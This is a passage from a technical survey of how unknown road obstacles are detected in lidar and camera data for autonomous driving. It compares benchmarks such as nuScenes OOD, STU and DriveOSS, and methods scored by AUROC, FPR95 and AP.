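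SearchAD also has no equivalent of CODA's risk criterion. Its text query for cows includes cows in a pasture next to the road. Detecting a distant cow behind a fence would count as much toward a detector's score as detecting one in the lane. Anyone using SearchAD to test obstacle detection would first have to sort the boxes by position.

The boxes are two-dimensional and drawn in camera images. Only two of the image sources, KITTI and nuScenes, also supply OpenAD's lidar scenes, and together they account for 22% of the images. Even for those images, a fair test of a lidar detector would need either new 3D boxes for the rare objects or the same error-prone projection into the image as with CODA. Someone would also have to check whether the laser hit the small or distant objects.

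## Treating labelled rare classes as unknown objects in lidar data

Some lidar datasets have 3D boxes around rare objects because their annotators labelled more classes than the official benchmarks use. nuScenes, for example, has boxes around strollers, animals and debris. Researchers can leave these classes out of a detector's training and then test whether it identifies these objects as unknown. This takes far less work than searching a million frames, but it requires a definition of "unknown" that works for a detector.

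### What is out-of-distribution for a detector?

For an image classifier that sorts handwritten digits, any picture without a digit is out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector, however, also learns a background class, which covers everything it should ignore. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that the target classes (the foreground) and the background together include every possible object, so nothing would be OOD by the classifier's definition.

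They therefore sort objects by three questions: whether the object belongs to the foreground, whether the training data represent it, and whether the detector boxes it. This gives eight categories:

| Object | In the training data? | Boxed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Yes | Yes | An ordinary car |
| Foreground | Yes | No | An ordinary pedestrian whom the detector misses |
| Foreground | No | Yes | A cyclist with a dog on his back |
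| Foreground | No | No | A person in a costume |
| Background | Yes | Yes | A common traffic cone boxed as a pedestrian |
| Background | Yes | No | A common bush |
| Background | No | Yes | An uncommon bike rack boxed as a pedestrian |
| Background | No | No | A sofa in the lane |

(The ordinary car, the missed pedestrian and the sofa are added examples. The others are theirs.)

Huang, Nguyen and colleagues define OOD relative to the foreground training data only, so everything except the first two rows counts as OOD, even bushes, which are common. But they try to recognise only the OOD objects that the detector has boxed. They leave foreground objects that the detector misses to other research, and argue that background objects without a box don't affect the detector or the software that uses its output.

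That is true of the bush, but a vehicle that relies on this detector alone may drive into the sofa. The scheme does not account for CODA's risk criterion, which is whether an object is in the way. It is suited to reducing false alarms, the problem that Huang, Nguyen and colleagues start from. In one of their examples, the detector labels a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86, which could make a vehicle brake hard for no reason.

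### Pasting objects into KITTI scans

To test methods for recognising such mistakes, they pasted objects into real KITTI scans. The detector was PointPillars, which divides a scan into vertical columns and was trained here on cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The objects came from four sources:

- the driving simulator Carla
- objects that KITTI labels as ones to ignore
- roadside objects in KITTI that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, such as potted plants and bike racks
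- vehicles from Waymo Open Dataset that are not targets in KITTI, such as diggers and scooters.

Each object was inserted at its original distance from the sensor, so that it had a realistic number of points, but in a random direction. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues kept an inserted object only if it overlapped no other object, it left the detector's other predictions unchanged, and the detector gave it a box with a confidence above 0.3.

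They then compared several ways of scoring how unfamiliar a boxed object is. *Max-softmax* is the detector's highest class probability, and a low value suggests an unknown object. The *uncertainty* scores come from running the detector several times with some of its units randomly switched off. Predictive entropy measures the overall uncertainty about the class, and mutual information measures how much the class predictions vary between runs.

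The other methods use the detector's internal features, a list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$ for each box. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these features lie from the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ of a known class $c$, relative to how much that class varies:

$$d_c(\mathbf{f}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)},$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of the features. An object far from every known class is probably unknown. A *one-class SVM* learns a boundary around the features of known objects and measures on which side, and how far from it, a new object lies. *Normalizing flows* learn a reversible function $g$ that turns the features of known objects into a simple distribution $p_Z$, such as a Gaussian. The probability density of a new object's features then follows from

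$$\log p(\mathbf{f}) = \log p_Z(g(\mathbf{f})) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial \mathbf{f}}\right|,$$

and a low density suggests an unknown object.

The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | All objects | Carla | KITTI, ignored | KITTI, mistaken for pedestrians | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flows | 90.3 | 93.6 | 85.8 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| Max-softmax | 90.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
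| Mahalanobis distance | 83.8 | 88.3 | 86.3 | 72.5 | 88.3 |
| Predictive entropy | 83.5 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| One-class SVM | 65.4 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| Mutual information | 60.5 | 45.0 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 67.5 |

The best method varies with the kind of object. Max-softmax performs best on simulated and ignored objects, normalizing flows on the roadside objects, and the Mahalanobis distance on the Waymo vehicles. Max-softmax is at a disadvantage on the roadside objects because they are in the test as objects the detector had already mistaken for pedestrians, often with high confidence. The top two methods are nearly tied overall, but a different mix of objects would change which method comes first. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining methods but did not test a combination.

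Pasting also leaves out the gap that a real object creates in the scan behind it by blocking the laser. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues consider this harmless because detector training often includes pasted objects. That argument is only partly convincing, because only the unknown objects in the test scans are pasted, so a method could separate them from the known ones by the missing gap alone.

### Using the classes that nuScenes leaves out

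Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* and propose a test that leaves the scans unaltered. Their nuScenes OOD benchmark uses the ten official nuScenes classes as known and nine void classes as unknown. They remove every training scene that contains a void-class object, so the detector never learns to treat these objects as background. The training data shrinks by about 35%, but the detector's mAP on known classes falls only from 55.6% to 54.1%.

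The validation set has 204,528 boxes around known objects and 4,513 around unknown ones:

| Unknown class | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Pushable or pullable object | 3,332 |
| Debris | 620 |
| Bicycle rack | 274 |
| Stroller | 131 |
| Police vehicle | 73 |
| Animal | 37 |
| Ambulance | 30 |
| Personal mobility device | 16 |
| Wheelchair | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the unknown boxes are in one class, which includes wheeled bins and shopping trolleys. There are also far fewer different objects than boxes. A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and is labelled twice a second, so a single dog that stays in view could account for all 37 animal boxes. The benchmark therefore provides weak evidence about detecting animals and none about detecting wheelchairs.

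Kösel and colleagues also propose a method that needs no real unknown objects for training, because it makes substitutes by rescaling known ones. They take half of the known objects that have at least five lidar points and scale the length, width and height of each one separately. Each scaling factor has an 80% chance of being between 0.1 and 0.5 and a 20% chance of being between 1.5 and 3. A car 4.6 metres long, 1.9 metres wide and 1.7 metres high might become an object 1.4 metres long, 0.8 metres wide and 3.4 metres high. About half of the new objects are smaller than the originals in all three dimensions.

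A small neural network then learns to tell the rescaled objects from the normal ones. Its inputs are the detector's features at the centre of the box, the box's position and dimensions, and the detector's class scores. A pedestrian box that is far too large, for instance, would suggest an unknown object. The detector doesn't change, and the extra network takes only about 2 milliseconds.

**Comparing objects with text.** Two years later, in *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that uses CLIP's text encoder. They train a small network to turn each object's features into a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that resembles CLIP's vector for a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." At test time, they compare $\mathbf{v}$ with the vectors $\mathbf{t}_i$ of ten such sentences, one for each known class, and compute

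$$s = \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert \max_i \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}_i).$$

A low $s$ means that the object is probably unknown. Unlike an open-vocabulary detector, ALOOD doesn't need anyone to name the unknown object.

The next table shows results, in percent, for two versions of the lidar detector CenterPoint. One divides the scan into small 3D cells (voxels) and the other into vertical columns (pillars). FPR95 here is the share of unknown objects accepted as known, following the convention for image classifiers. For AP, the unknown objects are the ones to find.

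| Method | Voxels: FPR95 | AUROC | AP | Pillars: FPR95 | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOD | 37.3 | 90.2 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 91.2 | 24.7 |
| Rescaling | 37.0 | 89.0 | 24.7 | 66.7 | 84.2 | 10.2 |
| Max-softmax | 44.6 | 88.9 | 13.7 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 19.3 |
| ODIN | 48.6 | 87.8 | 11.1 | 56.5 | 88.8 | 14.4 |
| MaxLogit | 55.9 | 85.9 | 10.0 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 11.2 |
| Detector's confidence | 63.0 | 85.1 | 7.9 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 10.2 |
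| Energy | 73.8 | 82.2 | 5.3 | 89.2 | 78.8 | 5.7 |
| Normalizing flows | 85.9 | 67.0 | 3.0 | – | – | – |

ODIN, MaxLogit and energy are other scores computed from the detector's class outputs.

Normalizing flows had the highest overall AUROC on KITTI but come last here, so the best method on one test can be the worst on another. The reversal doesn't prove that pasting caused the earlier success, because Kösel and colleagues rebuilt the method for a different detector and its AUROC varied a lot between training runs. The rescaling method is also inconsistent, doing well with voxels but worse than max-softmax with pillars.

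ALOOD is the most consistent method, but language may not be the main reason. When Kösel and colleagues left out the box's position and dimensions, FPR95 with voxels rose to 46.4% and AP fell to 13.1%, about the same as max-softmax. Much of the gain over that baseline therefore depends on the box's position and dimensions. This makes sense for a test full of bins and trolleys, whose sizes are unusual for a known class, but the box might help less with an object the size of a pedestrian.

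An AUROC of 90% also makes the method look more reliable than it would be in a vehicle. Suppose the detector boxed every labelled object in the validation set and the threshold were set to accept 95% of known objects. The rescaling method would then correctly flag about 2,800 unknown objects and wrongly flag about 10,200 known ones, so only about one flag in five would be right.

### Objects that never get a box

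Neither test counts unknown objects that the detector fails to box, which is the most dangerous failure. The KITTI test discards every inserted object that PointPillars doesn't box with enough confidence. The nuScenes benchmark scores only predicted boxes whose centres lie within half a metre of a labelled object's centre, so it also ignores correct flags on unlabelled objects. In one scene, the rescaling method correctly flagged a signboard that CenterPoint had boxed as a pedestrian, but this didn't count because nuScenes has no label for the signboard.

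In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) report that CenterPoint detected only 12.9% of the unknown objects in nuScenes, compared with 45.0% of the known ones. In Argoverse 2, which has denser scans, it detected 24.1% of the unknown objects and 50.2% of the known ones. An object counts as detected only if CenterPoint predicts a box with a confidence of at least 0.3 and a centre within 2 metres of the object's. With these settings, the roughly seven in eight unknown objects that CenterPoint missed in nuScenes would have no effect on the AUROC.

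For their main tests, Soum-Fontez and colleagues treated 11 rare Argoverse 2 classes as unknown, including dogs, strollers and wheelchairs. Their method resembles the rescaling method's small network, but this version was trained on the true labels of the unknown objects. They recomputed the scores with different minimum confidences and matching distances. The last column below multiplies the share of unknown objects that get a box by the share of those that the method flags as unknown when it accepts 95% of known objects. All figures except the settings are percentages.

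| Minimum confidence | Matching distance | Unknown objects boxed | AUROC | FPR95 | Boxed and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6 | 93.6 | 32.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 11.7 | 91.4 | 38.7 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 2 m | 26.2 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 13 |
| Lowest tested | 2 m | 38.9 | 84.9 | 62.8 | 14 |

(For the third row's settings, another table in the paper gives 24.1% boxed and an AUROC of 86.8%.)

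The detector finds the fewest unknown objects at the setting with the best AUROC. Strict settings leave only the clearest detections, which are easier to sort into known and unknown. Researchers could therefore raise their AUROC by making the detector miss more objects. Soum-Fontez and colleagues recommend reporting these settings and the share of objects that the detector boxes, which Kösel and colleagues did not report in 2024.

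Even at the most permissive setting, a network trained on labelled examples of the same classes finds only about one unknown object in seven. Performance drops without those labels. Training on rescaled objects gave an AUROC of 77.2%. Soum-Fontez and colleagues reached 81.9% by looking at the detector's boxes that overlapped no known object and treating the five most confident in each scan as unknown. This method finds real examples, but only if the training scans contain unknown objects and the detector already draws boxes around them.

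Soum-Fontez and colleagues make a weaker case for preferring their own design over Kösel and colleagues' network. When both were trained on true labels, the older network had the better AUROC, FPR95 and AP for unknown objects. They reject it because its AP for known objects was only 70.5%, against 99.7% for theirs. But known objects are so common that random scores would give an AP well above 90%. A network that separates known from unknown objects well should not score 70.5%, so this figure looks more like a problem with the calculation than a real drop in performance.

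### Unknown objects in the training scans

Among earlier open-set methods for lidar, OSIS segments known and unknown objects in a point cloud, while MLUC draws 3D boxes around them. Nekrasov and colleagues criticise OSIS for relying on the void regions of the training scans to contain unknown objects. They say that MLUC was tested under the same assumption, and that methods like OSIS did poorly on true anomalies in image tests.

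The test data were also limited. MLUC's developers used a private dataset called UDI, which has only 600 unknown test objects according to Soum-Fontez and colleagues, and KITTI, with vans and trucks as the unknown classes. A van is a much easier case than a plank on the road, because it looks so much like a car that a car detector will probably box it, and the method then only has to recognise that the label is wrong.

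The image benchmark BDD-Anomaly is closer to the nuScenes OOD benchmark. It holds out classes such as motorcycles by moving the images that contain them from the training set to the test set. This cleanly separates known from unknown classes, but motorcycles are ordinary objects on a road. The void classes in nuScenes are better in this respect because they include debris.

Removing scenes makes the benchmark less realistic. A manufacturer can't remove unlabelled debris from its training data, so a real detector may well learn to treat debris as background. The detector in the nuScenes OOD benchmark avoids this, at least for the nine void classes, so it may box more of these objects than a detector in a real vehicle would.

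### Open-vocabulary detection in 3D

Much of the work since 2025 has moved from flagging unknown objects to finding objects by name. Scores on nuScenes are hard to compare because papers hold out different classes. *HQ-OV3D* (2025) trains on labels for six classes and treats the other four (truck, bus, motorcycle and traffic cone) as novel. *Open-Vocabulary BEV Segmentation with 3D-Aware Geometric Constraints* (2026) holds out only truck, bus and motorcycle. *OV-SCAN* (Chow, Riddell and colleagues, 2025) counts all ten official classes as novel because it trains without any human labels.

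A class that is novel in this sense need not be rare, since common classes such as trucks can be novel too. *HQ-OV3D* follows a split that groups classes by shape, so that the novel classes have something in common with the trained ones.

Chow and colleagues create their own training labels. Grounding DINO looks for the ten class names in the camera images. Software matches each 2D box with a cluster of lidar points and searches for the 3D box that fits both best. They then use these 3D boxes to train a lidar detector, which learns to produce features similar to CLIP's image features so that objects can be identified using text. The process made about 319,000 training boxes, compared with 797,000 made by people.

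In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) skip the training. They give class names to SAM3, a model that outlines every object in an image that matches a text prompt, and collect the lidar points inside each outline. They discard points much nearer or farther than the median, because these probably belong to something in front of or behind the object. They then use simple rules to turn the remaining points into a box.

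Both papers use the official nuScenes metric, which has the same four distance limits as OpenAD's 3D test:

| System | Human 3D boxes used | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deniz and Koçyiğit, lidar and cameras | Only for average class sizes | 29.8 |
| OV-SCAN, lidar only | None | 31.1 |
| OV-SCAN, lidar and cameras | None | 33.8 |
| Deniz and Koçyiğit, with boxes borrowed from CenterPoint | All ten classes | 41.3 |
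| OV-SCAN, trained on human boxes | All ten classes | 49.8 |
| CenterPoint | All ten classes | 59.6 |

Placing the box accurately is a major difficulty. SAM3 outlines 84% of the labelled objects under the right name, and 88% under any name. It outlines 80% of trailers under the right name, but their final AP is only 0.9%. SAM3 often also outlines a trailer as a "truck", with higher confidence. The lidar usually hits only one side of a 12-metre trailer, so the estimated centre can be several metres off. Most roadside debris is much smaller, so its centre is easier to estimate. But Deniz and Koçyiğit fill in missing dimensions from the average size of each class, and debris has no useful average because it includes both planks and sofas.

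These scores don't show whether the systems would notice a strange object, because nuScenes scores only the ten official classes. Deniz and Koçyiğit note that a correct box around a police vehicle counts as a false detection, whereas in Kösel and colleagues' benchmark the vehicle is an unknown object that the system should flag. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) criticises the usual scoring more generally, because it measures how well a detector matches the list of names it receives, not whether it can discover anything beyond that list.

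Optimising for the official score could even make unknown objects harder to detect. Deniz and Koçyiğit also use SAM3 to check CenterPoint's boxes. If SAM3 finds none of the named classes at a box's position, they multiply the box's confidence by 0.6. This raises CenterPoint's mAP from 59.6% to 63.0%. But if CenterPoint detects a sofa as a car and SAM3 searches only for names such as "car" and "pedestrian", the check would probably lower that box's confidence, although it is the only box that could make the vehicle brake for the sofa.

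Argoverse 2 allows a broader test because it has 26 classes. *3D-MOOD* (2025) uses 11 of them as base classes and 12 as novel classes, including bollards, strollers and school buses, but it tests camera-only detectors. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025) uses both sensors but keeps only eight Argoverse 2 classes, to match nuScenes. OpenAD has the widest range of labelled objects, and its own general 3D detector found only 11% to 17% of the objects in unseen classes.

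*3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues at Waymo, 2026) reports the best open-vocabulary results so far on both Waymo Open Dataset and nuScenes. Its detector needs only lidar once it is trained. During training, software removes the ground and groups the remaining lidar points into objects without using a class list. Gemini 2.5 Flash then describes each object from the camera images, and the detector learns to match its features to the descriptions. The detector can therefore learn about objects that nobody named in advance. But removing the ground may delete flat objects, as in CODA's search. The part of the detector that places boxes also still learns from a separate set of standard 3D boxes, so it could fail to place a box around a rare object on the road even if that object was described well in training.

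*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a detector to recognise rare objects as known classes. Driving data contain few examples of classes such as debris and construction workers, so the detector also uses the outputs of two image models trained on far larger collections. One proposes 2D boxes for the class names, and the other estimates the distance of every pixel, which helps to place the boxes in 3D. The paper reports large gains on rare classes in nuScenes and in a private set of highway recordings. For a manufacturer that already knows it needs to detect debris, this is probably more useful than a detector that can only flag it as unknown, but someone must still specify the class in advance.

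## Recording unexpected obstacles with camera and lidar

Researchers can also record staged anomalies instead of searching for rare objects. They place a bucket or a chair in the lane of a quiet road and drive towards it with the sensors running. The object, the road and the sensor data are all real, but the researchers chose the object and its position.

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) presented an influential early dataset of this kind. They recorded 112 sequences in 13 street scenarios with a stereo camera, whose two lenses let software work out depth. The 37 types of obstacle vary in size and material, and the scenarios include uneven roads, distant objects and strong changes in light. As far as they knew, no earlier public dataset had focused on small hazards and lost cargo. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* counts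 42 object types and lists housing areas, parking lots and industrial areas around Stuttgart as typical settings. It also lists a category of "emotional hazards", such as animals and toys.

A large advantage of staging over mining is that researchers can compare their objects with the training data before recording and leave out any that a model may have already seen. *Lost and Found* has this advantage only in part. Huang, Berrio and colleagues report that 26 of its 37 obstacle types appear in both the training and test subsets. They also describe a later camera-only collection, RoadObstacle21, recorded in 12 road, light and weather conditions in Germany and Switzerland.

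Staging also avoids the filters used to build CODA and OpenAD. No detector or language model decides whether a scene enters the dataset, so a single shoe on an empty road is as easy to include as a row of cones. Annotators are less likely to miss an object because the researchers know where they put it. The researchers can also record the whole approach to each object.

Staged obstacles are not a natural sample of objects or places, because people choose objects they can buy, carry and quickly remove, and place them where traffic is light. An object's frequency in such a dataset is therefore not an estimate of its frequency on the road, and a detector that finds 80% of staged objects won't necessarily find 80% of real debris.

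### Staging obstacles for a 128-beam lidar

Public lidar recordings of staged obstacles were scarce for years. One collection, SOD, used a coarse 16-beam sensor, and two others were proprietary. Nekrasov and colleagues built STU to fill this gap, using a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras that cover 360 degrees around the car. It has 70 sequences with anomalies. They staged 68 of these and recorded the other two during ordinary driving on public roads, where they came across objects such as a bucket on a highway. They released 19 sequences for validation and kept the other 51 as a closed test set, for which other groups can submit predictions. Two natural sequences are too few to show whether staged objects are easier to find than real debris.

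A staged recording took four people. A spotter stood at each end of a quiet, slow road, a third person placed the object, and a fourth drove past it at no more than 50 km/h. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object at once. These precautions are responsible, but they probably leave very little moving traffic around the staged objects. For example, the protocol can hardly reproduce a busy highway where the car in front hides debris until it changes lanes.

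The objects included buckets, brooms, chairs, ladders, pillows, shoes, umbrellas, yoga mats and swimming noodles. Some of these could well fall off a truck, but the published list does not include common road debris such as tyres, sofas and mattresses.

To make sure that the objects were new to the models, Nekrasov and colleagues looked through two training datasets. They checked SemanticKITTI, a 64-beam lidar dataset with a label for every point and an "other-object" class for miscellaneous items, and nuScenes' classes for debris and for pushable and pullable objects. This is a stricter separation than void-class benchmarks attempt, but it depends on how finely one divides objects into kinds. STU includes indoor garbage bins and pots, and SemanticKITTI's "other-object" class includes trash bins and small pots, so a model could learn something about an indoor bin from an outdoor one.

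Every point in an anomaly sequence is an inlier, an outlier or unlabeled. Unlabeled points don't affect the score. They cover objects like parking meters and lamps, which appeared in the training scans without their own class. To find more of these objects, Nekrasov and colleagues checked what the baseline methods had flagged. This improves the labels, but it also removes some of the baselines' false alarms from the scoring, while different mistakes by a later method still count.

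The STU benchmark scores only points within 50 metres of the car and only objects with at least five lidar points, which excludes the faintest objects. STU's labels reach 150 metres, but SemanticKITTI's stop at 50. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop, even with no reaction time, so STU's scores apply better to city speeds than to highway speeds.

### How a respectable AUROC hides 58,000 false alarms

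The first methods tested on STU all start from Mask4Former-3D, a segmentation network that assigns lidar points to known classes. *Deep Ensemble* trains three copies of the network and uses their disagreement to detect unfamiliar objects. *MC Dropout* runs part of a single network 50 times with random units switched off. *MaxLogit* flags a point if its highest class score is low. The *void classifier* learns the unlabeled regions of the training scans as an extra class. *RbA*, short for "rejected by all", flags points that none of the network's predicted masks covers.

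These are their point-level scores on the closed test set, in percent:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | 86.7 | 58.1 | 5.2 |
| Void classifier | 86.0 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| MaxLogit | 84.5 | 81.5 | 1.0 |
| RbA | 66.4 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| MC Dropout | 61.5 | 82.4 | 0.1 |

RbA's FPR95 of 100% means that detecting 95% of the anomalous points requires flagging every normal point too. This is probably because the network assigns some anomalous points to a known class with full confidence, which puts them at the bottom of the anomaly ranking.

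Deep Ensemble's AUROC of 86.7% looks respectable by comparison. The earlier example of a scan of 100,000 points, with 50 on an unexpected object, can show how useful that score is, because its proportion of anomalous points is close to the real one. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports 193,879,969 scored points in STU's 1,960 validation scans, of which 87,499 are anomalous. On average, each scan has about 99,000 scored points, 45 of them anomalous.

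With the threshold set to catch 95% of the anomalous points, Deep Ensemble flags 47.5 of the 50 on average. It also flags 58.05% of the 99,950 normal points. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{0.95 \times 50}{0.95 \times 50 + 0.5805 \times 99{,}950} = \frac{47.5}{47.5 + 58{,}021} \approx 0.08\%.$$

At this threshold, about one flagged point in 1,200 lies on the object. Flagging points at random would give one in 2,000, so the method is less than twice as good as chance.

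The AUROC of 86.7% is consistent with this. It means that, on average, 13.3% of normal points score higher than an anomalous point, or about 13,000 points in a scan of this size.

Deep Ensemble's AP of 5.2% is well above 0.08% because AP also counts the top of the ranking, where the easiest objects are. On sequences with large objects, its AP is 14.4%, compared with 2.5% for small ones. Distance matters even more. AP is 8.5% between 10 and 20 metres but 0.03% between 40 and 50 metres. (Part of that fall is built in, because distant objects return fewer points and AP drops when the target becomes rarer.)

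Nekrasov and colleagues also ran four image-only methods on front-camera images and scored them on the lidar points within the camera's view. AP on the validation set ranged from 27% to 37%. RbA scored highest, though it had reached only 1.6% on the same set with lidar. The two tests cover different points, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what the camera adds. FPR95 was still between 62% and 78%, partly because the image models' training labels treat things like parking lots differently.

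### Teaching a network with raised patches of road

Two later methods from one group train the network on artificial outliers. In Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the network has two outputs for each known class, one for the class itself and one for an "unknown" counterpart. The anomaly score of a point $x$ is

$$\Delta E(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{unknown}} e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} e^{f_i(x)}},$$

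where $f_i(x)$ are the outputs. The score is positive when the evidence for "unknown" outweighs the evidence for all known classes together.

The network needs examples of unknown objects to learn this, but the benchmark's rules forbid training on real ones. A procedure called Point Raise makes substitutes by turning patches of road into lumps. It picks a patch with a radius of 25 to 75 centimetres, pulls the patch's farther points towards the sensor to make it compact, and lifts the points by 25 to 75 centimetres. When Li, Xiang and colleagues used the unlabeled points of the training scans instead of these lumps, validation AP fell from 10.7% to 1.5%.

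In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) next address the imbalance among known classes. Vegetation, road and sidewalk make up most of a scan, while people and bicycles often account for less than 1% of the points. A network tends to favour the common classes, so with a fixed score, a rare cyclist may be mistaken for an unknown object. The method learns a short vector for each class output that captures how the network typically responds. It compares each point's outputs with these vectors and multiplies the anomaly score by a weight based on the comparison.

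The artificial outliers are now also shaped by Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used for natural textures in computer graphics. The noise determines which parts of a road patch rise and by how much, up to 40 centimetres. The network also learns from void points, but with a softer target that doesn't require full confidence that they are unknown.

Validation AP rose to 74.2%. Without the learned prior that gives the method its name, AP was still 58.7%, more than five times that of the earlier method, so most of the improvement must come from the other changes, probably mainly the more varied lumps. Void points alone gave an AP of 2.1%. Treating them as just as reliable as the lumps gave 11.0%, so badly chosen outliers can undo most of the benefit of good ones.

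LIDO uses no outliers in training. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) present it in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*. For each known class, it builds a prototype $\mathbf{p}_c$, the average feature vector of correctly classified points, weighted by confidence. Training pulls each point's vector $\mathbf{f}$ towards the prototype of its class. A second branch keeps the classes apart and makes the vectors $\mathbf{f}'$ of known points long, in the hope that unfamiliar points will produce short ones. Apart from a rescaling of the first term, the score is

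$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \max_c \cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{p}_c)\right) H + \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lVert\mathbf{f}'\rVert^2}{r}\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the class probabilities, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $r$ is a fixed length threshold. A point scores high if it resembles no prototype, the network is undecided about its class, and its second vector is short.

The next table shows the closed test set again, in percent. The last column applies each FPR95 to the scan with 50 anomalous points.

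| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Normal points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | None | 86.7 | 58.1 | 5.2 | 58,000 |
| Relative Energy Learning | Raised road patches | 96.3 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 21,700 |
| LIDO | None | 93.7 | 34.3 | 15.0 | 34,300 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | Raised road patches, void points | 99.3 | 3.3 | 61.3 | 3,300 |

The 61.3% that Li, Xiang and colleagues report is four times LIDO's result, six times their own earlier one and more than ten times Deep Ensemble's. They describe it as more than ten times the previous best, but that is true only against Deep Ensemble. The improvement is still very large, although precision in the example scan is only 1.4% at the 95% threshold.

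By late 2026, scores on the validation set were much higher again. In *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report an AP of 90.0% and an FPR95 of 0.08% for their method, RGDB. The runner-up, COVAL, reaches an AP of 89.0%. One branch of RGDB learns to reconstruct the features of normal scenes and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. The other classifies points and trains on raised road patches as well as artificial boxes, cylinders and other solids. RGDB also uses up to four earlier scans, while competing published methods use one. In the example scan, RGDB would flag about 80 normal points along with the 47.5 anomalous ones, for a precision of 37%.

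These two results come from the public validation sequences, and earlier methods scored lower on the closed test. Neural Distribution Prior fell from 74.2% to 61.3%, and LIDO from 27.5% to 15.0%. RGDB would probably fall too, but it could drop a lot and still be well ahead.

It is less certain how much the artificial lumps have taught these networks about unexpected objects in general. A raised patch of road and a bucket in an empty lane are both small, motionless and surrounded by flat asphalt. A network can do well on STU by learning to flag anything that sticks up from the road, which is a useful rule for a vehicle but may work less well among parked bicycles, kerbs and snowbanks.

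Mosco and colleagues make similar criticisms of STU. They say that its scenes are simple, that it has few anomalies, and that its 128-beam scans differ sharply from the usual training data. They instead insert computer models of objects into scans from nuScenes, SemanticKITTI and a third dataset. They remove the points each object would hide and compute how strongly its surface reflects the laser, which is more realistic than simple pasting. On the nuScenes version with one object per scan, Deep Ensemble reaches 18.3% AP and LIDO 6.8%, whereas LIDO scores higher on STU.

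### DriveOSS adds night, rain and snow

STU was recorded in clear daytime weather. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) contains 52 sequences recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions, with six cameras and the same lidar model as STU. The 19 in-distribution sequences contain no labelled outliers. The other 33 contain unexpected objects, some placed by the team and some encountered in regular driving. The routes of the two groups don't overlap, so a model can't detect the outliers by memorizing how the same street looked in training. The validation and test sequences with outliers also come from separate places.

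An outlier here is any object outside 19 known classes that lies on the drivable surface or right beside it, so a bin on the far side of the pavement doesn't affect the score. CODA's risk criterion also considers location. Using location is sensible for driving, but makes it less certain that the objects are new to the models. The outliers include trash bins and shopping carts, and the models also train on SemanticKITTI, whose scans contain trash bins.

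The test set has eight clear-weather sequences but only two each for night, cloud, rain and snow. The clear sequences supply 77% of the anomalous test points, so the pooled scores mostly reflect performance in clear weather.

LIDO has the best AUROC (91.7%) and FPR95 (32.7%) on the DriveOSS test set, but its AP is only 4.4%, less than a third of its AP on STU's test set. A high AP should be easier to reach on DriveOSS, because its average test scan has about 300 anomalous points, several times as many as a scan in STU's validation set. RbA on Mask4Former-3D has the highest AP, 12.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. It ranks some objects near the top and others so low that no usable threshold would detect them.

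LIDO also segments the 19 known classes less accurately on the test sequences with outliers. Its mean IoU (mIoU) over these classes is 58.4% on the ordinary validation sequences and 41.0% on the test sequences, and its IoU for trucks drops from 74% to 15%. Both mIoU figures exclude the anomalous points, so mislabelled debris can't have caused the drop. New places and conditions are more likely causes, along with chance, since a few sequences may contain only a handful of trucks or motorcycles.

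For each model, Yan and colleagues also choose the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points in the validation set, relabel every test point above it as an outlier, and score the result. LIDO has the best outlier IoU of all the models, at 1.1%. If it also catches about 95% of the anomalous test points, that IoU implies roughly 88 wrongly flagged points for every real one. LIDO's mIoU for known classes falls further, to 23.0%, because so many correctly labelled points are relabelled as outliers.

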